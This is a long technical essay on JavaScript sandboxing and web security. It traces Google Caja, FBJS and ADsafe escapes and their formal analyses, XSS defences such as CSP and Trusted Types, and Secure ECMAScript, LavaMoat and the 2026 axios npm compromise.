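In IFRAME mode, Google serves the script author's HTML from a randomly generated subdomain of googleusercontent.com and displays it in an iframe. The browser's same-origin rule then stops it from accessing docs.google.com. However the author's code spells `window`, it gets the frame's own window. Google doesn't have to inspect the code beforehand, so the parser differences that Bentkowski exploited no longer matter.

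The browser can also remove powers that an ordinary iframe has. Google's *HTML Service* lists the powers that Apps Script restores, including scripts, forms, pop-up windows and downloads. Apps Script does not restore the power to redirect the whole browser window without a click from the user, so a malicious sidebar cannot by itself replace the document with a fake login page. Nagra and Samuel had complained about this power, among others, in 2010.

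The `allow-same-origin` permission on the list lets the framed page keep the origin of its own address. If Google served the frame from docs.google.com, a script with this permission could reach the surrounding page and remove the sandbox. Granting this permission alongside scripts is safe because Google serves the frame from a separate domain.

According to Google's *Enum SandboxMode*, the iframe version "imposes many fewer restrictions" than the Caja modes and runs the fastest, though it does not work in Internet Explorer 9. Developers still had to adjust some programs. Caja had blocked HTML forms from being submitted, so many developers attached their own code to the form's button. An iframe does submit the form, and Google's migration guide warns that the frame may turn into a blank page before the developer's code has finished.

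Apps Script lost some control over network access when it replaced Caja with iframes. A Caja host could withhold `XMLHttpRequest`, leaving guest code with no ordinary way to contact a server. Apps Script's iframes allow such requests if they are encrypted, so code in a frame can send any secret it receives from the host to an outside server.

### The archiving notice

Google announced that it would archive Caja on 31 January 2021 and would fix nothing after that, not even security problems. GitHub shows the repository as archived on 2 February. Google explained in the notice that nobody had actively maintained or developed Caja to keep up with the latest research on web security, and "as a result" Google's security engineers and outside researchers had reported several vulnerabilities.

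This is true, but neglect doesn't explain every flaw. In 2016 the developers were still fixing serious flaws within two weeks, and Bentkowski found his in code they were maintaining. The notice also doesn't explain why Google stopped investing in the project.

People have suggested that Google archived Caja because of low demand, the effort it required and better browsers, but these are inferences with varying support. Demand had clearly fallen. Between February 2019 and January 2020 the forum had only two active conversations, a security advisory and Power's question about performance, and one participant summed up the answer to Power as "not caja". The fashion for gadgets that led to the project had long passed, and the developers who still cared about the approach had moved to newer versions of SES outside Google. In January 2019 someone warned on the forum that the two companies working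 on those versions, Agoric and Salesforce, were unlikely to carry their fixes back to the original.

The argument about the work of maintaining Caja is also plausible, because as long as anyone used the sandbox, somebody had to check every new browser feature for ways to escape it. The 2017 advisory shows what happened when a feature was missed. As for better browsers, Google did say that iframes were faster and more capable, but it was talking about Apps Script, more than five years before it archived Caja.

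Google advised people who cleaned HTML and CSS with Caja to switch to Closure, a toolkit used in Search, Gmail, Docs and Maps. Google recommended no replacement to those who used Caja to run other people's JavaScript.

### Keeping untrusted markup from becoming code

Sites that only display a stranger's text or formatting have an easier task than Caja had, because they don't need to run any of the stranger's scripts. They now combine four defences.

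A sanitizer takes HTML from outside and removes every element and attribute that could run a script, leaving things like headings and bold text. The best-known one for browsers is DOMPurify. Sanitizers are exposed to the same kind of mismatch as Caja. Many parse the HTML, remove what is dangerous and write the rest out as text, which the browser then parses again, sometimes with a different result. Securitum (2020) published a DOMPurify bypass that relied on such a difference, and followed it with a description of efforts to prevent the whole class of attacks. Securitum also lists an earlier DOMPurify bypass and one for the Ruby library Sanitize. A sanitizer has less to get right than a JavaScript sandbox, but it needs updates for as long as a site relies on it.

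Contextual auto-escaping avoids the problem when the outside content is meant to be plain text. Developers write a page as a template with gaps, and the template system converts each value to suit the gap it fills. In ordinary text, it turns `<` into `&lt;`, which a browser displays as `<` but doesn't treat as the start of a tag. In a link, it must also check the address, because an address beginning with `javascript:` can run code without containing any `<`. (One of Caja's 2013 flaws was that its default rules sometimes let such addresses through.) The template system doesn't have to judge whether a value is malicious, because it converts every value.

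Auto-escaping does not protect code that bypasses the templates. Google's *Reshaping web defenses with strict Content Security Policy* (2016) says that auto-escaping helps developers avoid mistakes, but that bugs still slip into complex applications. Google had paid researchers more than $1.2 million for XSS reports in the previous two years.

Content Security Policy (CSP) is a second line of defence, for when an attacker has already got a script into the page. The site sends the browser rules about which scripts may run. Many sites wrote these rules as a list of trusted hosts. This works badly because a permitted host may also carry an old library, or a service that returns script on request, which an attacker can load and use to run their own code.

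*CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), a study by Google researchers, examined how well websites' Content Security Policies worked in practice. The researchers searched an index of about 100 billion pages and found policies on 1,680,867 hosts. Many of these policies were identical. Of the 26,011 distinct ones, 94.72% had flaws that let an attacker bypass them.

The stricter alternative is a nonce, a new random value that the server generates for each page. The server puts it in the policy and in each of its own script tags, and the browser refuses any script tag without it. An attacker who injects a tag cannot guess the value. *Defense-in-Depth Techniques for Modern Web Applications and Google’s Journey with CSP* (Spagnuolo and Weichselbaum, 2018) reported that Google was enforcing CSP on over half of its production web traffic. This shows that a large company can deploy CSP, but not how many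 attacks CSP stopped.

CSP controls which scripts run but, as URIports' *Beyond script-src* points out, not what a running script does with data. A site's own approved script can take a stranger's text and put it into the page as HTML. The orkut team's bold-text gadget had this flaw because it used `innerHTML`. Kotowicz's *Prevent DOM-based cross-site scripting vulnerabilities with Trusted Types* calls the place where the text comes from a "source", and a function or property that can execute it, such as `eval` or `innerHTML`, a "sink". This kind of XSS happens inside the browser and is called DOM XSS, after the document object model that scripts use to change a page.

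Trusted Types is a browser feature that restricts what code can write to sinks such as `innerHTML`. Once a site turns it on, the browser rejects ordinary strings there and accepts only a special object, which W3C's *Trusted Types* (2024) describes as "non-spoofable". Only functions that the site has registered as policies can make this object, so the gadget's author would have to pass the text through a policy, which could call a sanitizer. The object is a little like a capability, because it cannot be forged and lets code write to the page where a string would be rejected. Security reviewers can concentrate on a few policies instead of reading every line that touches the page. However, the browser does not check whether a policy is any good, and will accept one that returns its input unchanged.

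Google had strong reasons to want this, since XSS accounted for more than a third of its bug-bounty payments in 2018, according to Bjarki Guðmundsson, one of its security engineers. By July 2021 it had deployed Trusted Types on 130 services, including Photos and Contacts, and it reported no DOM XSS in any of them, according to Security Boulevard's *Google fights DOM XSS with Trusted Types* (2021). PortSwigger's *Google checks rise of DOM XSS with Trusted Types* says Google had been using the feature since 2019.

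This is the best result for any of the four defences, but those services all used Google's main web framework, and other companies' older code may be harder to convert. In *Eliminating XSS by adopting Trusted Types*, Guðmundsson (2021) gave a more cautious estimate, based on Google's bounty reports, that Trusted Types prevented at least 61% of DOM XSS.

For years the feature protected only some visitors. Chrome and Edge have had it since 2020, but Safari added it in version 26, and Firefox, the last of the four, did not add it until February 2026, according to Website Spec. Even so, developers could find the unsafe assignments by testing a site in Chrome and fix them for visitors using any browser.

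## FBJS and ADsafe: what formal analysis found in JavaScript subsets

Caja had two simpler rivals. Facebook's FBJS confined applications that outside developers wrote for users' profile pages, and ADsafe, which Douglas Crockford designed at Yahoo!, confined advertisements. Between 2009 and 2011, several groups of researchers analysed them mathematically. They found ways to escape both sandboxes and worked out what a language must guarantee to keep programs written in it isolated from one another.

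### Renaming code and checking it

Facebook put applications in the page itself, without an iframe, so that they could interact with the rest of a profile. Its servers added a prefix to each application's top-level names, so that `document` became something like `a12345_document`. Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly explain in *Run-Time Enforcement of Secure JavaScript Subsets* that Facebook supplied an object under the new name to control the application's access to the real document. Facebook also replaced `this` with `$FBJS.ref(this)`, which returned `null` if `this` was the global object, and `o[e]` with `o[$FBJS.idx(e)]`, which blocked blacklisted property names.

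ADsafe used a checker named JSLint to accept or reject an advertisement's script without changing it. JSLint rejected `this`, `eval`, `with` and a list of dangerous property names such as `constructor`. It also rejected `a[i]`, because `i` might contain one of those names, but accepted `a[+i]`, because `+i` is always a number. A script that passed could reach the page only through a library object called `ADSAFE`.

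In September 2009 someone posing as the telephone company Vonage bought an advertisement on the *New York Times* site, then changed it to take over the reader's window and promote fake antivirus software. Checking scripts suited the advertising business because an advertisement may pass through several networks on its way to a page. Finifter, Weinberger and Barth (2010) point out in *Preventing Capability Leaks in Secure JavaScript Subsets* that each network can run the same checker, whereas it is hard to confirm that somebody else has rewritten a script correctly.

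Checking also avoided much of the slowdown caused by rewriting. Finifter and colleagues found that Caja slowed property reads by 21% for programs in Cajita, its small language, and by 1,493% in Valija, its version for ordinary JavaScript. Their tests only read or wrote properties, so whole programs would have slowed down less.

Unlike Caja, FBJS and ADsafe left the shared built-in objects changeable and relied on lists of forbidden names instead of approved ones.

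### Objects that change their answer

The FBJS function `$FBJS.idx` checked a property name against the blacklist and returned it if it was allowed. But a program could supply an object instead of a name. JavaScript converts an object to a string by calling its `toString` method, and here it did so twice, once for the check and once for the use. An attacker could write a `toString` that returned "good" the first time and the forbidden name "caller" the second.

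Facebook had tried to prevent this by testing whether the supplied value was an object. In Safari, the test missed some of the internal objects that hold a function's variables, and Maffeis and colleagues used one to break out of the sandbox. Facebook added a special check for Safari. The researchers considered this fix fragile because other browsers might have similar objects. They proposed converting the value to a string once, then checking and using that string.

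ADsafe had the same weakness in the function that created page elements. Its code worked roughly like this:

```
if (o != "script") { return document.createElement(o); }
```

An object that returned "div" the first time and "script" the second produced a script element, where the advertisement could put any code. Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly, in *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications* (2010), also found an ADsafe function that returned the global object when called without arguments, and another that exposed real page elements. Crockford promptly fixed all three.

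### Protecting gadgets from each other

Suppose a page contains a budgeting gadget that can read the user's spending data but has no network access, and a game that can contact its own server but can't read private data. If the gadgets can pass messages to each other, the budgeting gadget can give the spending data to the game, which can send it to its server, even if the sandbox protects the page perfectly from both.

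Maffeis and colleagues showed how two FBJS applications could do this. The first runs:

```
({}).toString.channel = "message";
```

The braces create a new, empty object, but its `toString` function belongs to a prototype that every object on the page shares. The first application attaches a property called `channel` to that function, and the second application reads it from an empty object of its own. Neither application touches the page's document or uses a forbidden name. FBJS's prefixes don't prevent this because FBJS added them to variables, not to the properties of shared objects.

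The gadgets in this example cooperate, but a malicious gadget can also use a shared object to attack an honest one. If it replaces a built-in function that the honest gadget calls, it receives whatever the honest gadget passes to that function. *Isolating JavaScript with Filters, Rewriting, and Wrappers*, by the same three researchers, therefore assumes two untrusted programs on the page instead of one, and counts an attack as successful if it reaches either the page or the other program.

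The page was also vulnerable to this kind of interference. Facebook's own code often called functions through a shared built-in method, `bind.apply`. Maffeis and colleagues replaced that method from inside an application. When the page received a message from Facebook's server, it called their version and passed it an object through which they could reach the global object. Facebook had isolated applications from the page's variables, but not from functions the page depended on.

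A component may also need protection from its host. *Language-based Defenses against Untrusted Browser Origins*, a later paper by Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and Maffeis, presents a JavaScript subset for components such as sign-in code, which has to run on websites its author does not trust.

### Authority safety and capability safety

Fixing one shared function at a time does not rule out other channels. In their 2010 paper, Maffeis and colleagues looked for a property of a whole language that would let a host isolate any two programs written in it from each other.

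They describe a running program as a heap *H* (the contents of memory) and a term *t* (the code to run). An action reads or writes one property of one object. The authority of *t*, written auth(*H*, *t*), is a set of actions that includes everything *t* might do to the objects in *H*, and may also include actions *t* never performs. One program can influence another if it can write something that the other can read.

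Suppose *t* runs to its end and changes the heap from *H* to *K*, and let *u* be any other code. The language is authority safe if two conditions hold:

- If *t* wrote nothing that *u* had authority to read, *u*'s authority stays the same: auth(*K*, *u*) = auth(*H*, *u*).
- If *t* did write something that *u* could read, *u* can gain at most the authority that *t* had, plus authority over newly created objects: auth(*K*, *u*) ⊆ auth(*H*, *u*) ∪ auth(*H*, *t*) ∪ new.

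The first condition is a precise version of Miller's "only connectivity begets connectivity". The second prevents a program from giving away more authority than it has. Maffeis and colleagues prove that in a language that meets both conditions, a host only has to check the gadgets' initial authority. The gadgets remain isolated if no gadget's initial authority includes a forbidden action or can influence the authority of a gadget that runs after it. The theorem covers gadgets that run one after another, each to completion. On a real page, gadgets take turns for as long as the page is open, since each click can start one again.

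Capability safety is a stronger requirement. Here a capability identifies a resource, such as one property of one object, and comes with permission to read it, write it or both. A program holds the capabilities that appear in its code, and a capability's authority is limited to what a program can reach from it by following readable references. The language is capability safe if the combined authority of a program's capabilities covers everything the program can do, and if running code can change any one capability's authority only within limits like the two above.

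Capability safety implies authority safety. A program's authority is the union of the authority of its capabilities, so limiting what each capability can gain also limits what the program can gain.

The researchers also describe a JavaScript subset, similar to FBJS, that is authority safe although it does not appear to fit the object-capability model. Its programs can use global variables, so what they can reach depends on both the current contents of those variables and the references they already hold. The subset closes the `toString` channel by making the properties of built-in objects read-only. A language can therefore isolate programs without object capabilities, but capabilities give programmers a practical way to decide what each program can access.

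For Caja, Maffeis and colleagues proved capability safety for a simplified version of Cajita. The proof assumes that `getPub` and `setPub`, which check a guest's property reads and writes, work correctly and never let a guest obtain `eval` or certain other built-in functions. Cajita had no formal specification, so the researchers inferred its rules from the published code and documents. They say their result applies to Cajita's design, not its implementation. They also left out the translation from Valija.

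### Checking the library that guests can call

Even in a safe language, a host can give away an object by mistake. Taly, Erlingsson and colleagues, in *Automated Analysis of Security-Critical JavaScript APIs* (2011), use the example of a page that lets guests add entries to a log but not read it. The log is an array named `priv`, and guests receive an object with two functions:

```
var api = {
  push:  function (x)    { priv.push(x); },
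  store: function (i, x) { priv[i] = x; }
};
```

Neither function returns the array. But a guest can call `store` with the string "push" instead of a number to replace the array's `push` method with the guest's own function. When the guest next calls `api.push`, JavaScript runs that function with the array as `this`, so the guest can read the whole log.

Taly and colleagues built ENCAP, a tool that looks for such leaks. It translates the host's library into a list of facts about which variables and properties can refer to which objects. It adds an imaginary attacker who can call every function in any order, with any value the attacker can obtain, and derives new facts until it finds no more. If the attacker could obtain a protected object, ENCAP reports a leak. Because it ignores the order of statements and merges different calls to the same function, it can report leaks that do not exist.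 The researchers proved that it cannot miss a real one, provided all the code follows the rules of their language, SES-light.

SES-light was JavaScript's strict mode with frozen built-in objects, a restricted `eval`, and no getters or setters (functions that run when code reads or writes a property). No browser supported it directly. Taly and colleagues wrote a script to imitate it in browsers that supported strict mode, but had not proved the script correct.

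ENCAP analysed ADsafe's library of about 1,700 lines in five minutes and 27 seconds and found a leak that reviewers had missed for years. ADsafe kept real page elements in a property named `__nodes__`, which JSLint stopped guests from using. But `ADSAFE.lib`, the function for registering a guest's own library, accepted any name, including `__nodes__`. An attacker could use it to put a fake element where ADsafe expected a real one. ADsafe would then call a method of the fake element and pass it a real element, from which the attacker could reach the whole document.

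The attack passed JSLint and worked in Firefox, Chrome and Safari. Yahoo! adopted the fix immediately, and ENCAP verified that the repaired library prevented guest code from obtaining the document object under SES-light's rules.

In *ADsafety*, Politz, Eliopoulos and colleagues (2011) checked the same library with a type system, which classifies the values in a program and confirms, without running it, that each function receives and returns the right kind. They defined a type called Widget for everything a guest may hold, including numbers, strings, its own functions and ADsafe's wrappers, but not real page elements. Every function ADsafe offered to guests had to accept any Widget values and return only a Widget value. If the library passes, no series of calls can give a guest a page element.

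Crockford had told the researchers that ADsafe should guarantee four things. The results differed for each:

| Intended guarantee | Result |
|---|---|
| Guests cannot load new code | Proved after repairs |
| Guests cannot get direct references to page elements | Proved after repairs |
| Guests cannot change the page outside their own area | Not proved, because it depends on JSLint's HTML checks, which the type system did not cover |
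| Guests cannot communicate with each other | False |

Crockford withdrew the last claim after supplying a counterexample himself. Guests could leave messages on the shared `concat` function of lists, much as the FBJS applications had done with `toString`.

One repair was to JSLint, which had accepted the forbidden name `__nodes__` in quotation marks. Another bug was in the function that set an element's style. The function searched the new value for "url" to stop guests from loading outside files, but a guest could again supply an object that produced one string during the check and another when the browser used it. In Firefox, this let a guest load and run a script.

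The type checker checked the library in 20 seconds, so a developer could run it after every change. Politz and colleagues had to restructure some of the code first, and they could not verify eleven of the library's 1,800 lines. They tested the claim that every program JSLint accepts fits the Widget type, but did not prove it.

### What the proofs left out

The proof for Cajita covers the language core but not the host's handwritten wrappers, so a host could give a gadget a real page element without violating the theorem. ENCAP and the type checker were designed to find this kind of mistake, but neither was ready for Caja. ENCAP produced many false alarms on Cajita's library because nearly every function passed its result through `freeze`, and ENCAP did not distinguish between the calls.

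Both tools also needed a description of the browser's own objects, which lie outside the core language. Politz and colleagues wrote about 500 lines of types by hand for the few browser functions that ADsafe used, and acknowledged that this would not scale to a sandbox that offered more of the page. Taly and colleagues assumed that every method of a page object exposes the entire document. This avoids missing leaks, but it also flags libraries that return only harmless results from such methods.

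Politz and colleagues also assumed, as ADsafe's documentation required, that the host page would not add dangerous methods to built-in objects. Finifter and colleagues tested how often real sites met this condition. They loaded 90 of the 100 most popular US sites, leaving out the adult ones, in a modified browser that recorded which objects were reachable. On 53 sites, an ADsafe advertisement could have used properties the page had added, and on 33 (37%) at least one of those properties would have let the advertisement take over the page.

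One of these was a method on people.com for taking characters from the end of a string. If the caller asked for more characters than the string had, the method returned `this`. An advertisement could call the method detached from its string, in which case `this` was the global object. Finifter and colleagues proposed prefixing all of a guest's property names so that, without permission, the guest could not name anything the page had added.

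Changes to JavaScript can also invalidate a proof. The Cajita result applies to the third edition of ECMAScript, and the fifth was already out. Even a stricter version of the language can make a safe interface unsafe. Taly and colleagues give the example of a function that deletes a secret variable from `this`, if `this` is an object, and then returns the variable. Under the old rules, `this` was the global object, so the function deleted the secret before it could return it. Under the newer rules, `this` is undefined, so the function deletes nothing and returns the secret.

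## Secure ECMAScript: who adopted it and for what

Mark Miller, one of Caja's designers, later became chief scientist of Agoric, a company that builds a platform for financial programs on a blockchain. Agoric's engineers continued developing Secure ECMAScript (SES), the layer that had let Caja run guest programs with hardly any rewriting. According to its documentation, *SES*, the library starts "where the Caja project left off". The language guests write in is now also called Hardened JavaScript. It is ordinary strict-mode JavaScript, except that the built-in objects are frozen and a guest starts without any powerful global objects. Browsers do not support it directly, so SES is a shim, a library that imitates a feature the JavaScript engine lacks.

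Agoric's early versions gave guests a separate realm with its own copies of the built-in objects. *Realms-shim Security Updates* (Warner, 2019) explains that this left the host's built-ins unfrozen and powerful, and that in September 2019 outsiders found four ways for a guest to get hold of one and escape. Agoric then sped up work on a simpler design, in which host and guests share one frozen realm and a leaked built-in object is of no use to an attacker.

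### Lockdown, harden and Compartment

A host program calls `lockdown()` once, before it runs any untrusted code. This freezes the built-in objects that every program in the realm can reach, such as the array and function prototypes. The two FBJS applications that left each other messages on the shared `toString` function would now get an error when they tried to write to it.

Freezing alone does not make every built-in safe, so lockdown also changes some of them. It blocks access to `Function` through a function's `constructor` property by putting a dummy there that only raises an error. It replaces functions that would reveal the computer's language settings to a guest. In Chrome and Firefox, it hides the record of function calls attached to an error, which can reveal how files are laid out on the host's disk. Lockdown leaves the host's own powers, such as `document` and `fetch` (the browser's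 function for contacting servers), available in the environment where the host runs.

`harden(object)` protects the objects that a host makes and hands out. JavaScript's own `Object.freeze` is not enough, because it fixes only the properties of the one object. Van Cutsem, in *A Practitioner’s guide to Hardened JavaScript*, describes a log that Alice should only write to and Bob should only read. If the host freezes the log, Bob can't replace its `write` function. But the function is a separate object that isn't frozen, so Bob can still attach a false `apply` method to it, which runs whenever somebody calls `write` through `apply`. `harden` prevents this by freezing the log and every object it can reach from the log through properties and prototypes.

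The host still has to decide what to hand out. If Bob gets the whole log, he can write to it even if it is hardened, so the host should pass him only the `read` function, which should return a copy of the messages. If it returned the real list, Bob could empty it.

The third operation, `Compartment`, runs a guest's code. Slightly simplified, a host might write:

```
const guest = new Compartment({ globals: { print } });
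guest.evaluate("print('Hello'); fetch('https://example.com');");
```

The guest prints its greeting and then stops with an error, because the host gave it `print` but not `fetch`. Each compartment has its own global object, its own modules and its own versions of `eval` and `Function`, which run code with access only to that compartment's globals. Code that a guest builds from strings at runtime is therefore as confined as the rest of the guest, so the host doesn't have to forbid it.

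Compartments share the frozen built-ins, so an array made in one compartment passes an `instanceof Array` check in another. Each iframe has its own realm and its own `Array`, so the same check fails between iframes, and libraries that rely on it work incorrectly.

A new compartment also has no working clock or random-number generator, but a host can supply either if a guest needs it. Caja gave both to every guest, even though they could leak information.

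According to *SES*, a guest in a new compartment can't change the shared built-ins, contact anything outside the compartment or measure time, as long as SES and everything beneath it work correctly. The documentation calls such guests "glorified calculators". They become useful when the host gives them something to act on, and the host is then responsible for what they can do with it.

### A frozen counter that still counts

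The difference between a frozen object and an unchanging one is easy to miss. A host might make this counter:

```
lockdown();
let count = 0;
const counter = harden({
  up()   { count += 1; return count; },
  read() { return count; }
});
```

`Object.isFrozen` returns `true` for both `counter` and `counter.up`, and a guest that tries to replace `up` with its own function gets an error. But the first three calls to `counter.up()` return 1, 2 and 3. The number is stored in the variable `count`, which only the counter's two functions can access. `count` can still change because `harden` follows only properties and prototypes. The project's website, Hardened JavaScript, describes such an object as "tamper-proof but not immutable or pure".

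If the number were a property, as in `counter.count`, `harden` would freeze it and the first call to `up` would fail. Programmers have to keep a hardened object's changing state in variables like this one.

Hidden state matters for security when two guests share the object. Suppose the host gives the counter to both the budgeting gadget and the game from the previous section. The budgeting gadget can call `up` once for every dollar in the user's account, and the game can call `read` and send the total to its server. Lockdown and the compartments closed the other routes between the two, but the host opened this one by sharing the counter. If the host gives only `up` to one guest and only `read` to the other, information can still travel from the first to the second, but not back. To close the route completely, the host must give each guest a separate counter.

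The same applies to `Map`, JavaScript's built-in lookup table. After hardening, no guest can tamper with a map's methods, but anyone who holds the map can use those methods to add and remove entries.

### No HTML, no CSS, no page

Caja also handled a gadget's HTML, CSS and page elements, but SES covers only JavaScript. A compartment starts without a `document`, so a host that lets guest code draw on a page must supply tamed elements, either its own or someone else's.

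It was reasonable for SES to stop there, because several of Caja's worst failures came from the part that SES dropped. In 2019, for example, a renamed `<title>` element let unfiltered tags through. SES is easier to keep correct because it does less. But a site that wanted Caja for its original purpose, letting strangers' gadgets draw on the page, could not simply switch to SES. Van Cutsem lists industrial uses of these techniques and credits only Caja with embedding third-party HTML.

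### Contracts, wallet plugins and devices

Agoric uses SES to confine smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and control digital assets. Contracts by different authors have to interact, and a bug that lets one take over another can cost money. A contract doesn't display anything on a web page, so it doesn't need the HTML support that SES lacks.

A blockchain also benefits from restrictions that other users may find annoying. Many computers run the same contract and must all get the same result, but a contract that read the clock or drew a random number could get a different result on each machine. Warner lists this as a reason for removing `Date.now`, which returns the current time. Agoric therefore needed to remove it even from contracts it trusted.

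MetaMask makes a cryptocurrency wallet that runs as a browser extension and holds the keys its users need to sign transactions. Outside developers can extend it with plugins called Snaps, which MetaMask confines with Hardened JavaScript. This is the use of SES most like the gadgets of 2007, because a stranger's program runs close to something valuable and needs a few powers to be useful. A plugin without a reference to the keys can't read them. But if the wallet gives a plugin a function for requesting signatures, the compartment can't distinguish a payment the user wants from one the plugin's author wants. The wallet has to check that separately, for instance by asking the user.

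Moddable makes XS, a small JavaScript engine for embedded devices, and uses compartments to confine programs on those devices. According to Van Cutsem, the purpose is to let owners of connected products script them safely. XS has compartments built in, so it doesn't need the shim. Moddable's *XS Compartment* (2022) calls them "lightweight virtual hosts" and warns that the programming interface will probably change, because it follows an early proposal for the JavaScript standard. The single-realm design suited XS particularly well. The older design required a second set of built-in objects, which XS had no way to make, according to Warner.

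No one seems to have counted how many products use SES. Its documentation and website name Agoric, MetaMask and Moddable, but give no number of contracts, plugins, devices or users. In 2019 Warner wrote that the libraries were "not yet widely used". Download figures from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, wouldn't show how many products use SES, because build servers fetch the same package repeatedly. The named adopters show that companies with a lot to lose trust the design, but they are a small group, and one of them develops SES.

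### LavaMoat: a list of powers for every package

MetaMask also uses SES for code that its own developers chose to include. Van Cutsem's *Object-capability security for JavaScript applications* quotes a 2018 estimate by npm that the average modern web application had more than 1,000 modules and that 97% of its code came from npm. In an ordinary Node.js program (Node.js runs JavaScript outside the browser), every package can read files, contact servers and start other programs, so a library that formats dates has the same ambient authority as the code that handles the keys.

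LavaMoat puts each package in its own compartment. It first examines the packages and generates a policy file that lists the global objects and system modules each one uses. The developers review the file, and when the application runs, each package gets only what the file lists for it. Endo, the project that maintains SES, describes LavaMoat as handing out capabilities "according to evident need".

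The policy might list no powers for a date library. If an attacker takes over the library and adds code that sends data to a server, the old policy blocks it. If the developers generate a new policy for the new version, it will include a line giving a date library network access, which a reviewer has a good chance of noticing. Van Cutsem points out that reviewers can also spend their time on the packages with dangerous powers instead of reading all thousand.

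However, "evident need" is a weaker standard than it sounds. LavaMoat can detect that a package uses the network, but not whether it should. If the package was already malicious when the developers first generated the policy, the policy will allow the powers it uses from the start. The policy also needs upkeep. An upgrade that needs a new power will fail until somebody approves it, and a developer who has approved fifty harmless changes may not read the next one closely.

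### LavaMoat and the axios compromise

On 31 March 2026 an attacker took over the npm account of a maintainer of axios. Axios is a library for sending web requests, and 174,000 other npm packages depend on it. The attacker published two malicious versions, which stayed available for about three hours. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) reconstructs the attack in enough detail to test what LavaMoat could have done.

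Version 1.14.1 of axios had the same source code as the version before it. The attacker's one important change was to add a dependency called `plain-crypto-js`, a copy of the genuine `crypto-js` library with an added install script. No code in axios loaded this dependency, but npm runs install scripts automatically, so anyone who typed `npm install axios` without specifying a version got both packages and ran the script.

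The script detected the operating system, then downloaded and started a remote-access program. It then deleted itself and replaced its package description with a clean copy, so that anyone who checked the folder later would find no trace of an install script. The remote-access program was meant to send the attacker a listing of the user's folders and then check for commands every minute. Because of the attacker's mistakes, the Windows version never started its main function, and the Linux version crashed in containers and automated build systems after sending the first listing.

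LavaMoat's compartments could not have stopped any of this. They exist only inside a running application, and the install script ran before the application started, as an ordinary process with all the authority of the developer who ran the command. The application never loaded `plain-crypto-js`, so the compartments would have had nothing to confine later. An attacker who controls a developer's machine can also change the policy file or the build tool, and *SES* warns that a compromised build tool can undo all of SES's guarantees.

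If axios had loaded the malicious package while the application was running, LavaMoat would probably have stopped the attack. The script needed Node's modules for writing files and starting programs, and LavaMoat would have withheld both because the existing policy would have had no entry for `plain-crypto-js`. If the developers had generated a new policy, it would have shown that a supposed cryptography library could start other programs.

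The attacker could also have put malicious code into axios itself. This is harder to stop, because axios sends requests and its policy must let it use the network. A malicious version could have copied every password and access token that passed through it to another server without any change to the policy file. LavaMoat could at most have kept it away from files and programs that axios had never used. The email assistant that has to both read and send mail poses the same problem.

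Either of two simpler measures stopped the attack, according to the security training organisation SANS: pinning axios to an exact version in a lockfile, or not running install scripts in the build system. The LavaMoat project has a separate tool for the second, allow-scripts, which runs install scripts only for packages that a developer has approved. It would have stopped this attack by preventing the script from running, rather than by limiting what the script could do.

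### Endless loops and stubborn libraries

A guest in a compartment shares a thread with the host and every other guest in its realm, so an endless loop in one guest stops them all. A guest can also use up all the memory. Caja had the same weakness, and SES isn't designed to fix it. The remedy is to run the guest in a separate process or worker that the host can shut down. Hardened JavaScript recommends combining both boundaries, with the process limiting how much time and memory the guest can use and the compartment controlling which objects it can use.

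Guest code that needs a precise clock should run in its own process, with no confidential data in it, because the clock makes possible the timing attacks that SES otherwise prevents.

Reading a property of a guest's object can run a function that the guest has attached to it. That function may raise an error or call back into the host while the host is halfway through a task. FBJS and ADsafe could be broken with objects that returned a different value the second time. SES leaves it to the host to avoid these problems, for example by using promises, which let the host finish its current task before any guest code runs.

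Most existing libraries run under SES unchanged, according to its documentation. Caja, by contrast, needed a second language, Valija, to run the popular libraries of its day. When a library does fail under SES, the usual cause is a quirk that JavaScript's designers call the "override mistake". A library can normally give an object its own version of an inherited property by assigning to it, but the assignment fails if the object inherits the property from a frozen prototype, even though it wouldn't change the prototype. Lockdown works around this for properties that libraries often override, such as `toString`, but assignments to less common ones can still fail. The library's author can fix this by defining the property in a longer way, and SES's developers report that most authors they ask are willing to. Igalia's *Summary of the February 2025 TC39 plenary* (2025) reports that the standards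 committee is also looking at a new kind of locked object without the quirk.

A library that needs to modify the built-in objects must run before lockdown. But SES has to trust any code that runs that early, so this doesn't work for a library that the host wants to confine.

### SES's own security flaws

SES has also had security flaws. After the four escapes of 2019, GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Ses package* lists one advisory each in 2022, 2023 and 2025. The 2022 advisory concerned how `harden` treats typed arrays, which are lists of raw numbers. The flaws in the other two let guest code get around its compartment.

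The 2023 flaw involved the `import` expression, which loads a module while a program runs and had already broken Caja in 2017. SES searches the guest's text for import expressions and rejects them, but the search missed one that came directly after the three dots of the spread operator, the same kind of mistake Bentkowski had found in Caja. A guest could use the missed expression to send information out. It could also run any code in Node.js, which can load a module from text contained in the address itself.

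The more of its environment a host controlled, the better it could protect itself before updating. GitLab says that, on the web, a strict Content Security Policy removed most of the danger. A device maker using XS could remove all of it by building an engine that could not load modules at run time.

The 2025 flaw exposed the host's variables. If a script on the page declared `const apiKey = "..."` outside any function, a guest in a compartment could read `apiKey` by name. A student at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology found the flaw, and version 1.12.0 fixed it, according to GitHub's *GHSA-h9w6-f932-gq62* (2025). Some sites had been safe by accident because their build tools converted such declarations to an older form that did not leak.

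In June 2021 three outside engineers spent four weeks reviewing SES and found nothing that its developers did not already know about. A second review, led by MetaMask the following month, found no critical flaws. These reviews are some evidence of quality, and three advisories in the six years after 2019 is a better record than Caja's. But fewer people may have been attacking SES, and its safety still depends on JavaScript engines that other companies keep changing. According to its documentation, SES guarantees protection only on an engine that follows the 2021 ECMAScript standard and adds no syntax that gives guest code access to a changeable object.

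### Where the standards proposals stand in 2026

If compartments were part of JavaScript, browser makers would have to consider them whenever they added a feature, and SES would no longer have to catch up. The developers of SES have been working towards this in TC39, the committee that maintains the JavaScript standard. TC39 moves proposals through numbered stages. At Stage 1 it is exploring an idea, and at Stage 2 it expects the feature to become part of the language eventually. At Stage 2.7 the design is complete but still needs tests. At Stage 3 TC39 recommends that browser makers build the feature, and at Stage 4 the feature is finished.

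Compartments reached Stage 1 in 2020 and have stayed there. TC39's *Compartments* lists sponsors from Agoric, Moddable and Salesforce, among others, but none from a major browser maker. The latest draft, TC39's *Module & ModuleSource API* (December 2022), covers only module loading.

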